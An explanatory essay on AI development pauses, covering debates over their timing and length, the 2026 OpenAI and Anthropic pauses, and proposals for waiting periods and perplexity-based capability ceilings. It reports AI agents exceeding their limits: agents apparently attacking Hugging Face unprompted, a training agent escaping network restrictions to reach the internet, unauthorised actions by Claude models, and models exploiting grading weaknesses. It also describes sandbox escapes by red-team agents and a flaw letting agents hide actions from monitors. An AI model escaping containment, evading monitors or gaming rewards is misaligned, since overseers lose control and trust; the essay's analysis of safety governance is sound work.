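People who want a pause also disagree about when it should start. If developers stop early, overseers can still follow most of what the models do, while stopping later means they can learn more from studying the models and have better AI assistants. One option in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten described was a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI became dangerous and last as long as the leading side could pause without losing its lead. With a two-year lead over China, that would be slightly less than two years. But developers might not know that they were close to dangerous AI, or how large their lead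 was, and supporters advised being very conservative about both.

As a reason for waiting, Nora Belrose argued that research done before there were interesting AI systems to study had produced ideas that still confuse the field. Daniel Filan replied that some of that early work had been right. *The Checklist*, written from the point of view of Anthropic's safety staff, treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority for the same reason, since much of their work depends on access to the newest technology.

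The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for better assistants in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He hopes for a "sweet spot", a range in which AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but not yet able to get past people's safeguards and overpower them. He thinks developers should try to stay in that range as long as possible and use AI labour to strengthen alignment, monitoring and security. His argument assumes that such a range exists, that developers can recognise it and stay in it, and that people can tell whether research done by AI is good. Chen and colleagues' study supports the last assumption for problems with clear tests, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt it for other problems.

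*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, bases its four plans on how much time is politically available. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. Plan B assumes that the US government makes its companies' lead a national priority, which leaves one to three years for safety. In Plan C, a leading company uses much of its own lead of two to nine months for safety. Plan D covers a company that does not take the problem very seriously but employs a small group who do. Under Plan A, researchers could check AI work slowly and discard whatever they did not understand. Under Plan C, they would have to hand much of the safety work to AI systems within months and hope they had judged those systems correctly.

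In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when building superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because ageing and disease will kill these people if nothing changes. In many versions of his model, the best course is to move quickly to a system with general human-level ability and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

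A much simpler model shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would extend lives so much that the years spent waiting hardly count. The value of waiting t years is then proportional to

V(t) = (1 − p(t)) × e^(−mt)

where p(t) is the chance of catastrophe after t years of safety work and m is the rate at which people die in the meantime. Let p start at 20% and m be 1% a year. If safety work halves the risk every two years, the best wait is about 5.7 years. If it takes 20 years to halve the risk, the best choice is not to wait at all, because deaths during the delay outweigh the gain in safety.

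These numbers are invented, but they show that how long to wait depends mostly on how fast safety research reduces the risk. This also favors pausing late if researchers learn much faster from advanced models. The model counts only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations would give much less weight to m and might wait far longer.

Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, doubts that companies can rely on AI to speed up safety research and calls their plans for doing so "nebulous".

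The argument for waiting for better research subjects is much weaker than it was in 2023, because developers have not finished studying the failures of the models they already have. The argument for waiting for better assistants is stronger, but people also have to be able to check what the assistants produce. If today's AI doubles a team's output and the team can check 90% of it, the team gets 1.8 times as much usable work as it did without AI. If a later model quadruples the team's original output but the team can check only 40% of it, the team gets only 1.6 times as much. Waiting would help only if the ability to check research improved along with the ability to do it.

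### How long

Proposed pauses range from weeks to decades. The shortest is close to Anthropic's current delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run. In six weeks, a company could make repairs it already knows how to make, search its old records and run many 48-hour rounds of automated alignment research. It could also complete one four-week test of an agent, but would have little time to fix any problems it found and no time to repeat the test.

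A short pause may also delay less than it seems to. In the 2023 debate, most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so a six-month ban would have stopped very little. Companies now release models more often, and Anthropic has postponed an actual run, so its six-week pause should cause at least some delay.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That would be enough time to complete the example above with four times the labour, and to repeat long tests until the repairs held. The extra time could make operational practice much more reliable, but interpretability would probably not be ready, based on his 2025 estimate.

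Lifland replies that, even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He and Amodei are partly answering different questions, since a risk can be greatly reduced and still be large. But Amodei wrote in his second essay that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he has not shown that two years would be enough to do so.

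Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until researchers solve the critical problems in alignment, which could take decades. They argue that researchers have not yet solved much easier problems, since users can still jailbreak frontier models and the models still lie and exploit loopholes despite their developers' best efforts. A decade would give interpretability time to mature and let researchers start again if their attempts at a new theory of alignment failed. But nobody can list the steps that would lead to such a theory, so we can't calculate how long it would take.

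| Length | Work it could complete | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Repairs that engineers already understand, searches of old records, many short experiments | Anything that needs repeated long tests |
| One to two years | Reliable operational practice, several rounds of long tests and repairs, better monitors for existing models | Reliable interpretability, and confidence about much more capable systems |
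| A decade or more | Possibly reliable interpretability and a well-tested theory of alignment | Unknown, because nobody knows all the steps |

The time available may be shorter than the time needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Even a one-year pause would therefore require some cooperation from China if the United States wanted to keep its lead. A very long pause would also face technical limits. In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten test of an online forecasting tool, severely restricting everyone's computing power delayed the projected arrival of transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070.

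One or two years looks reasonable for fixing the failures developers already know about. No proposal gives a schedule for making superintelligence safe, so a pause with that aim would have to end when the work is done, not on a fixed date. It is therefore important to agree in advance how developers would prove the work is done.

### Whether the lessons would apply to stronger models

People who favour continuing argue that new failures appear only in new models. If so, much of what researchers learn in a pause may not apply afterwards. Scher and colleagues share this worry, but they think building more advanced AI in order to learn from it would be too dangerous. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in AI so advanced that people could not recover from a failure.

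The best recent evidence of transfer comes from Chen and colleagues, whose methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. But those models were all far behind the frontier, and none was likely to undermine the research on purpose. The experiment with Sonnet 5 used production models, but its student was only slightly more capable than its teacher (158 points on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 156), so it provides little evidence about a model several generations ahead.

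How much work carries over to new models probably depends on the kind of work. A rule that gives a named person the authority to stop an agent applies to any model, as long as that person can still understand the alarm. Engineers have to refit a detector for each model, but they will already know how to build it. Training data that stops one model from flattering users might do nothing for a model that flatters for another reason. Tests may be the least reusable.

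Developers could measure this during a pause without building a new model, because they have kept several generations of models. A team could develop a safeguard using only GPT-5.6 Sol, then apply it unchanged to Astra. If it caught 90% of staged incidents on Sol and 80% on Astra, the company could estimate how much protection it loses in one generation. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar approach to undiscovered failures, in which an AI is trained on past generations to predict which new failures will appear in the next one. These tests cover only the changes between existing generations, so they could miss a sudden change in a future model, such as the ability to fool its overseers consistently.

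Small losses also add up over several generations. If each new model makes a fifth of the remaining lessons useless, about 26% still apply after six models. If each makes only 5% useless, about 74% do. Restarting in stages would let a company replace what had stopped working after each step, but each step would need time for testing, so this slow work would continue after the pause formally ended.

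## What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work twice in the second half of 2026. These pauses were far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, but they show what a company can get done in a few weeks. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had withdrawn its long-running model from internal use, and Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model from the public before releasing it, as The Next Web recounts.

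| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face, then signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | An agent in training reached the internet | Unauthorised actions by Claude models in tests | No incident; Anthropic raised its own standard |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Outside hacking tests, riskier training environments, some product development | Pretraining of the next frontier model; general release of new frontier models |
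| What continued | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products | Probably customers' use of released models | Other training, model releases | Smaller research projects; existing models |
| Length | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks | At least six weeks |
| Work done | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents on its defences, then repairs | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Restricted computing clusters, over 18,000 security issues fixed, over 100 more staff moved |
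| Restart | Job by job, under new security rules | 1 October, after repairs and further tests | Teams returned after meeting security criteria | January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security |

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, it shut down the service that runs code for its training jobs, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

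A second reason for caution came on 7 August. Astra had played no part in the attack, but early tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards at that level, and no earlier model had reached it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI then allowed work on Astra only in its most secure research environments.

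Most of the work was security engineering. OpenAI put code written by its models into stronger sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back always-on permissions. It redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. The monitor with the 30-minute alert target dates from the same weeks.

For as long as it runs, that monitor adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so with a fixed amount of computing power OpenAI can do about 17% less of that work. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, making up the difference takes about seven weeks, so by this measure the monitor delays the work it covers by more than the two-week pause did.

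OpenAI individually reviewed the jobs it had stopped and let each resume once it met the new rules. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the people working on safeguards lost the least time. OpenAI acknowledged that many other jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

The chips did not stand idle for long. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, and most of what Astra-class experiments still used until 6 August went into testing the new safeguards. Then came the extra restrictions on Astra. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If A is what Astra-class models used before the restrictions and B is what all the others used, then

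0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

and B was about 2.9 times A. Astra's share therefore dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

The restrictions reduced work on OpenAI's most dangerous model until the safeguards were ready, as OpenAI intended, but they did very little that week to slow research as a whole. OpenAI concluded that when new controls free up computing power, researchers will find other uses for it. A pause meant to slow a company down would have to limit those uses too.

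OpenAI had said it would use smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards before starting the largest one. It restarted that run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experiments. Six days later it released Astra, built on its largest training run up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### A test of the August repairs

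On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, half the target time. But the automatic shut-off failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If this was a top-priority alert, staff took five times as long to stop the agent as OpenAI's August rules allowed.

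Detection had clearly improved. In the spring, OpenAI's engineers had needed about two months to understand what their agents were doing. One agent contacting one chatbot is probably easier to spot than hundreds of agents leaving each other messages, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. But a monitor is of limited use if nobody can act on its alerts quickly, and the August work had not fixed the slow response.

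OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break its own defences. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing separate incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. It also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

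OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* takes the 11-day figure from OpenAI, which seems to count from the day of the incident. The wider stop began later, so it was probably shorter. OpenAI mentioned only training and internal use when it announced the restart, which suggests that customers kept access to Astra throughout.

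During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI had kept limited internet access after July for a few services that handled measurements, logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

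They also found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. The developers released one after OpenAI told them about the danger, so people who had never used an OpenAI model also benefited from the pause.

These findings reflect badly on the August restart, because OpenAI had resumed its largest run behind defences that its own agents broke through about a month later, after less than two weeks of trying. OpenAI had told these agents to escape and spent a vast amount of computing power on the attempt, and a model in ordinary training would usually try less hard. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without being told to.

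OpenAI patched the flaws, improved its shut-off and decided to train frontier models without internet access until it had better safeguards. Unlike a monitor, a complete disconnection does not become less effective as models improve. But OpenAI had also believed that the agent in September was offline, so the new rule will work only if the engineering actually cuts the connection.

OpenAI's evidence for restarting came mostly from OpenAI itself. It reported that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from OpenAI's monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. It did not publish this finding until 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed.

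The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but that they had not verified the fixes.

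### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's first pause followed the incidents it had disclosed in late July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. For several weeks it had also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks and workplaces in which models practise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. Like OpenAI in August, it did so after much of the pause had happened.

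Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and had pretraining researchers work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet a set of security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

This is a better rule than a fixed date because a team cannot wait out the deadline with its repairs unfinished, and a team that finishes early can return to its own work. How much the rule achieved depends on how demanding the criteria were, which Anthropic set itself.

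The halt to outside hacking tests is harder to judge. Some of the summer's incidents began in misconfigured test environments, so it made sense to stop using those environments until someone had checked them. But developers also use hacking tests to find out what a new model can do. If a company keeps training while the tests are off, it knows less and less about its newest models. OpenAI's September pause avoided this problem by stopping training and evaluation together.

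It is also hard to tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, a period that includes the months of the pause. Progress might have been faster without the pause, but several weeks of partial restrictions did not stop the company from finishing new models.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

The November delay is the only one of the four pauses that did not follow an incident. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had no credible suspicion of an incident, and that it had raised the standards a company must meet before training its next generation of models. A company that pauses in advance does not wait until someone may already have been harmed, but it has to choose which problems to work on without a recent failure to learn from.

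Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Many come from the teams that make the models more capable, so the transfers slow that work while speeding up safety work. The transfers may matter more than the six-week pause itself, especially if people stay in their new jobs after January.

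Much of the security work aims to prevent theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. This removes the risk that an attacker gets in through a flaw in a supplier's software, but new software has flaws too, and far fewer outsiders will look for them.

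Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many remain. Amodei described the number as typical of what companies find when they search with AI.

A second search can help estimate how many issues remain. Suppose another team searches a copy of the systems from before the repairs and finds 2,000 issues, 1,800 of them already on the first team's list. The first search then probably caught about 90% of all issues, so the total would be around 20,000, with some 2,000 still unfixed. If only 1,000 of the 2,000 were on the list, the total would be about 36,000, and half would remain. Both estimates assume that the teams searched independently. If both teams relied on Claude, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the true total would be higher than estimated.

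On alignment, Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Before adopting a major new training method, it also now assesses whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Overseers can already follow less of Astra's reasoning than they would like, and if the next design obscures more of it, they may never regain that visibility. The rule addresses this risk, which better security cannot do.

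During the delay, customers can still use the existing models, and smaller research projects continue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, but such a pause does not by itself stop a company's staff from using them. Anthropic plans only a 14-day wait before new models may help with research on their successors. METR had already found staff using models that the public had not seen. A long hold on release could widen the gap between the models staff use and those the public can use, which makes it more important that outside evaluators can see what happens inside the company. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

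As of 3 December, pretraining was still scheduled for January, Rojas reported. According to UA.News, Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security progress by then. This gives the company a reason to finish the security work, but the company will also decide whether that work is finished, and it will do so a few weeks after its shares began trading.

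### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei writes of "costly delays" in launching models. Neither gives a figure, and companies benefit from making their restraint sound expensive. There are several ways to estimate the cost.

Between 20 July and 1 October, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its leading models for about 25 of 73 days. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% in 25 days and about 27% in the six weeks of Anthropic's delay. These are rough upper limits on the progress the companies lost in those periods, because other research continued. OpenAI's own figures on computing also suggest that the loss was modest once its researchers had found other uses for their chips. The new security rules and monitoring will keep taking up some resources after training resumes.

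Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. On these numbers, the delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage mainly against its American rivals.

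Those rivals kept releasing models. Astra came out in the same week as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and initially scored five points below it on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Willison (2026) noted that Astra also scored below Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3 and no higher than its predecessor, Sol.

A few days later, Artificial Analysis revised the index, and Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. The earlier ranking had made the summer's pause look like a large setback, but neither ranking shows how Astra would have done without a pause.

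Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the internet, Reuters reported. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the month Anthropic had planned to start its next pretraining run. These companies had probably planned their releases long before and had no obligation to wait, but a company that paused could not count on the others to pause too. It also could not expect much help from the US government. The day after OpenAI announced its September pause, Condon reported that President Trump had said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

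OpenAI complains that it makes these decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Its rivals also lacked timely information about OpenAI's decisions. A rival that learned on 18 August of a pause that had already happened, or on 23 October of a restart three weeks earlier, could hardly have timed its own work to match.

There is also a risk that safeguards weaken once a pause is over. OpenAI deliberately made the first controls on its long-running model conservative and later adjusted them to interrupt less work, according to IT Brief UK. Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety at OpenAI, warned that Astra's extra safeguards might sometimes stop legitimate work and said the company would try to minimize this. Fewer false alarms make a safeguard more useful, as long as it still catches real problems. But staff and customers notice every false alarm and may never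 hear about an action that the monitor missed.

### Less to show on alignment

Most of the pauses' results were in security, partly because engineers know how to secure an open network connection, while alignment training is still unreliable. By 18 August, OpenAI had also begun to apply its alignment training at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It aimed to discourage unsafe behaviour, make models more honest about what they had done, and stop them from exploiting weaknesses in how they were graded.

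The September incident, in which an agent reached the internet, suggests that such training is still limited. The agent did this even though its rewards were set up correctly, and it lost reward afterward. OpenAI decided not to train that model any further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. A penalty makes an action less likely in future but cannot prevent the first attempt, so the incident does not prove that the method fails in the long run. It does explain why OpenAI relied on cutting the connection when it restarted.

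The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the same conclusion. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that news of it came on 28 September, three days before training resumed, and followed safety concerns from OpenAI's researchers. The model had probably received at least some of the new alignment training, but it behaved worse than its predecessor.

OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a model it could have sold. But it withdrew the model instead of repairing it, and it resumed training frontier models before it had shown that the next one would behave better. By November, its researchers were describing how they had developed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

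## Slowing down without stopping

The pauses of 2026 ended when the company concerned decided it had done enough. The proposals that Amodei and OpenAI published on 30 November would replace such decisions with standing rules under which development would continue. Amodei wants a waiting period before each new model may be used to help build its successor. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until safeguards are good enough.

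### Amodei's five principles

The waiting period is part of a law that Amodei wants Congress to pass. He thinks the law needs at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei calls this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks today's models can't do it but that models may soon be able to.

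He wants the law to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the first three elements would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework for a California law and keeps a separate one of its own. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

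The speed limit is easier to check than a risk report. Inspectors would need to know when a company finished training a model and when staff first used it to work on the next one, and computer records could show both.

### A wait before each new model

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait may also get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei compares the rule to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

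A fixed delay can slow a process that keeps speeding up. Suppose the first generation of models takes 120 days to build and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The next four take 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, so the fifth is ready after 232.5 days. If developers have to wait 75 days after finishing each generation before starting the next, the four waits add 300 days, and the fifth generation is ready after 532.5 days.

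Without waits, the number of days needed for n generations is

240 × (1 − 1/2^n)

Each generation takes up half the time left before day 240, so the total never exceeds 240 days, however many generations follow. With a wait of w days between generations, the total becomes

240 × (1 − 1/2^n) + w × (n − 1)

and the second part grows by w days every time.

| Generation | Days to build it | Ready with no waits | Ready with 14-day waits | Ready with 75-day waits |
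|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2 | 60 | Day 180 | Day 194 | Day 255 |
| 3 | 30 | Day 210 | Day 238 | Day 360 |
| 4 | 15 | Day 225 | Day 267 | Day 450 |
| 5 | 7.5 | Day 232.5 | Day 288.5 | Day 532.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | Day 239.8 | Day 365.8 | Day 914.8 |

The wait takes up nearly all of each later generation's time, so a 75-day wait allows fewer than five generations a year, however good the models become at research. A 14-day wait allows up to 26.

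Real development times could not keep halving like this, because experiments and training runs take time even if the researchers are very fast. The evidence so far also shows AI speeding up research without a runaway process. If every generation kept taking 120 days, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 134 days and a 75-day wait to 195. Anthropic's rule therefore slows development little at today's pace and would matter more if progress accelerated.

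The wait also guarantees people some time with each model before it helps build another. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 60. Two weeks is enough for many short tests but not for a four-week test of an agent. For outsiders to do serious checking, the wait should be near the top of Amodei's range.

A waiting period does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. A company limited to five generations a year would have reason to put more computing power and more new methods into each one. Overseers would have longer to study each model but would also face bigger changes between models.

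### Research that continues during the wait

The example assumes that work on the next model stops during each wait. But Amodei's rule restricts only the new model, so older ones can continue the research.

Suppose each generation does research twice as fast as its predecessor. While the first generation waits its 75 days, the model before it can do five-eighths of the work on the second. The second is then ready on day 217.5 instead of day 255. If older models keep working during each wait, the fifth generation is ready on day 345, and the waits have delayed it by 112.5 days instead of 300. The limit of five generations a year also disappears, because the older models that do the work keep getting faster. The tenth generation arrives around day 407 instead of day 915.

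Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found much the same with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. The exact figures depend on a forecast of unprecedented events, but the much simpler example above shows the same weakness in the proposal.

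Congress could close this gap by banning all work on a successor during the wait. The original calculation would then hold, but the ban would amount to a short pause in every generation, and Amodei opposes pausing. A milder rule could hold back the two newest generations instead of one, so the models doing the research would be further behind.

Regulators also have to decide what counts as a new frontier model. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least five points higher than the current best on some index. A company could train three models, each two points better than the last, and never have to wait, although the third would be six points above the original best. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. But they would still have to choose the index and decide when a model that continues to train through reinforcement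 learning has become a new one.

The exemption for safety work has a similar problem, because some safety work also improves capabilities. If engineers use the new model to fix training tasks that reward cheating, its successor may learn to do those tasks better as well as more honestly. It still makes sense to let a new model help find its own faults, since older models may be worse at it. Embedded evaluators could check how staff use the exemption, if the company lets them see enough.

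### A ceiling that can rise

OpenAI's proposal limits how capable models may become relative to people, not how soon they may help with research. Developers could raise the limits as they gained confidence in their methods for safety, security and alignment, and as human capabilities grew. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main requirement at the first threshold, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

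A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki had suggested that developers stay below a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). For example, a new monitor might have to catch 95% of staged incidents even when the model wrote down none of its reasoning. The developers would then agree on the next limit and what they had to do to pass it.

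Companies could work as fast as they liked below the ceiling. Those that reached it would in effect enter a conditional pause, which could last a week or many years depending on how long the milestone took. This arrangement suits work that nobody can schedule, but it also gives companies a reason to accept weak evidence that they have met the milestone.

OpenAI has not explained how to measure capability relative to people. It is also unclear whose abilities count. If the comparison includes people using AI tools, the limit would rise whenever the tools improve. If it includes only unaided people, models already exceed the limit in some subjects, and the limit would have to allow for that. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the essay does not name a body to make that decision.

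### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity, OpenAI's suggested basis for these thresholds, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, its perplexity over N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model gave the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.693 and −2.079, which average −1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), a model that always chose among ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10, and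 one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is 1.386 in this example. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training. The table converts OpenAI's figures into perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

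| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful written reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences are small, but they add up over a long text. Multiplayer.it's *OpenAI propone dei limiti per l'IA* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as about 0.83, so GPT-6.2 Astra improved on it by 0.07. Over 100 tokens, an improvement of that size makes a model about 1,100 times as likely to produce exactly the right sequence.

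In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques, including reinforcement learning, mostly bring out what that process has produced. He therefore expects progress in prediction to be a good guide to how capable models can become. He also argues that perplexity would remain a usable measure however much of the research AI takes over.

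New abilities have appeared as perplexity fell, but nobody knew in advance which would appear at which score. OpenAI had given its models unsolved math problems for more than a year before a model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce important results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects other abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that it will speed up work on monitoring enough to keep pace.

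A limit based on perplexity could take effect earlier than a conditional pause that relies on tests for dangerous behaviour. Developers can measure perplexity, a form of prediction error, throughout pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit.

Developers do not have long to agree on a first limit. Another improvement the size of the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra would bring OpenAI's score to about 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects surprises. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's next internal model already scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki does not propose a number for the first limit in his essay, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026).

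### Weaknesses of the measure

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four weaknesses of the metric that Pachocki concedes. The most serious for a safety limit is that perplexity doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. Written reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

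Companies also train and test on different data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same 12-byte phrase equally well, each with a total error of 3.6. If one splits the phrase into four tokens and the other into three, their log-perplexities are 0.9 and 1.2. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, since both models have an error of 0.3 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested a measure of this kind.

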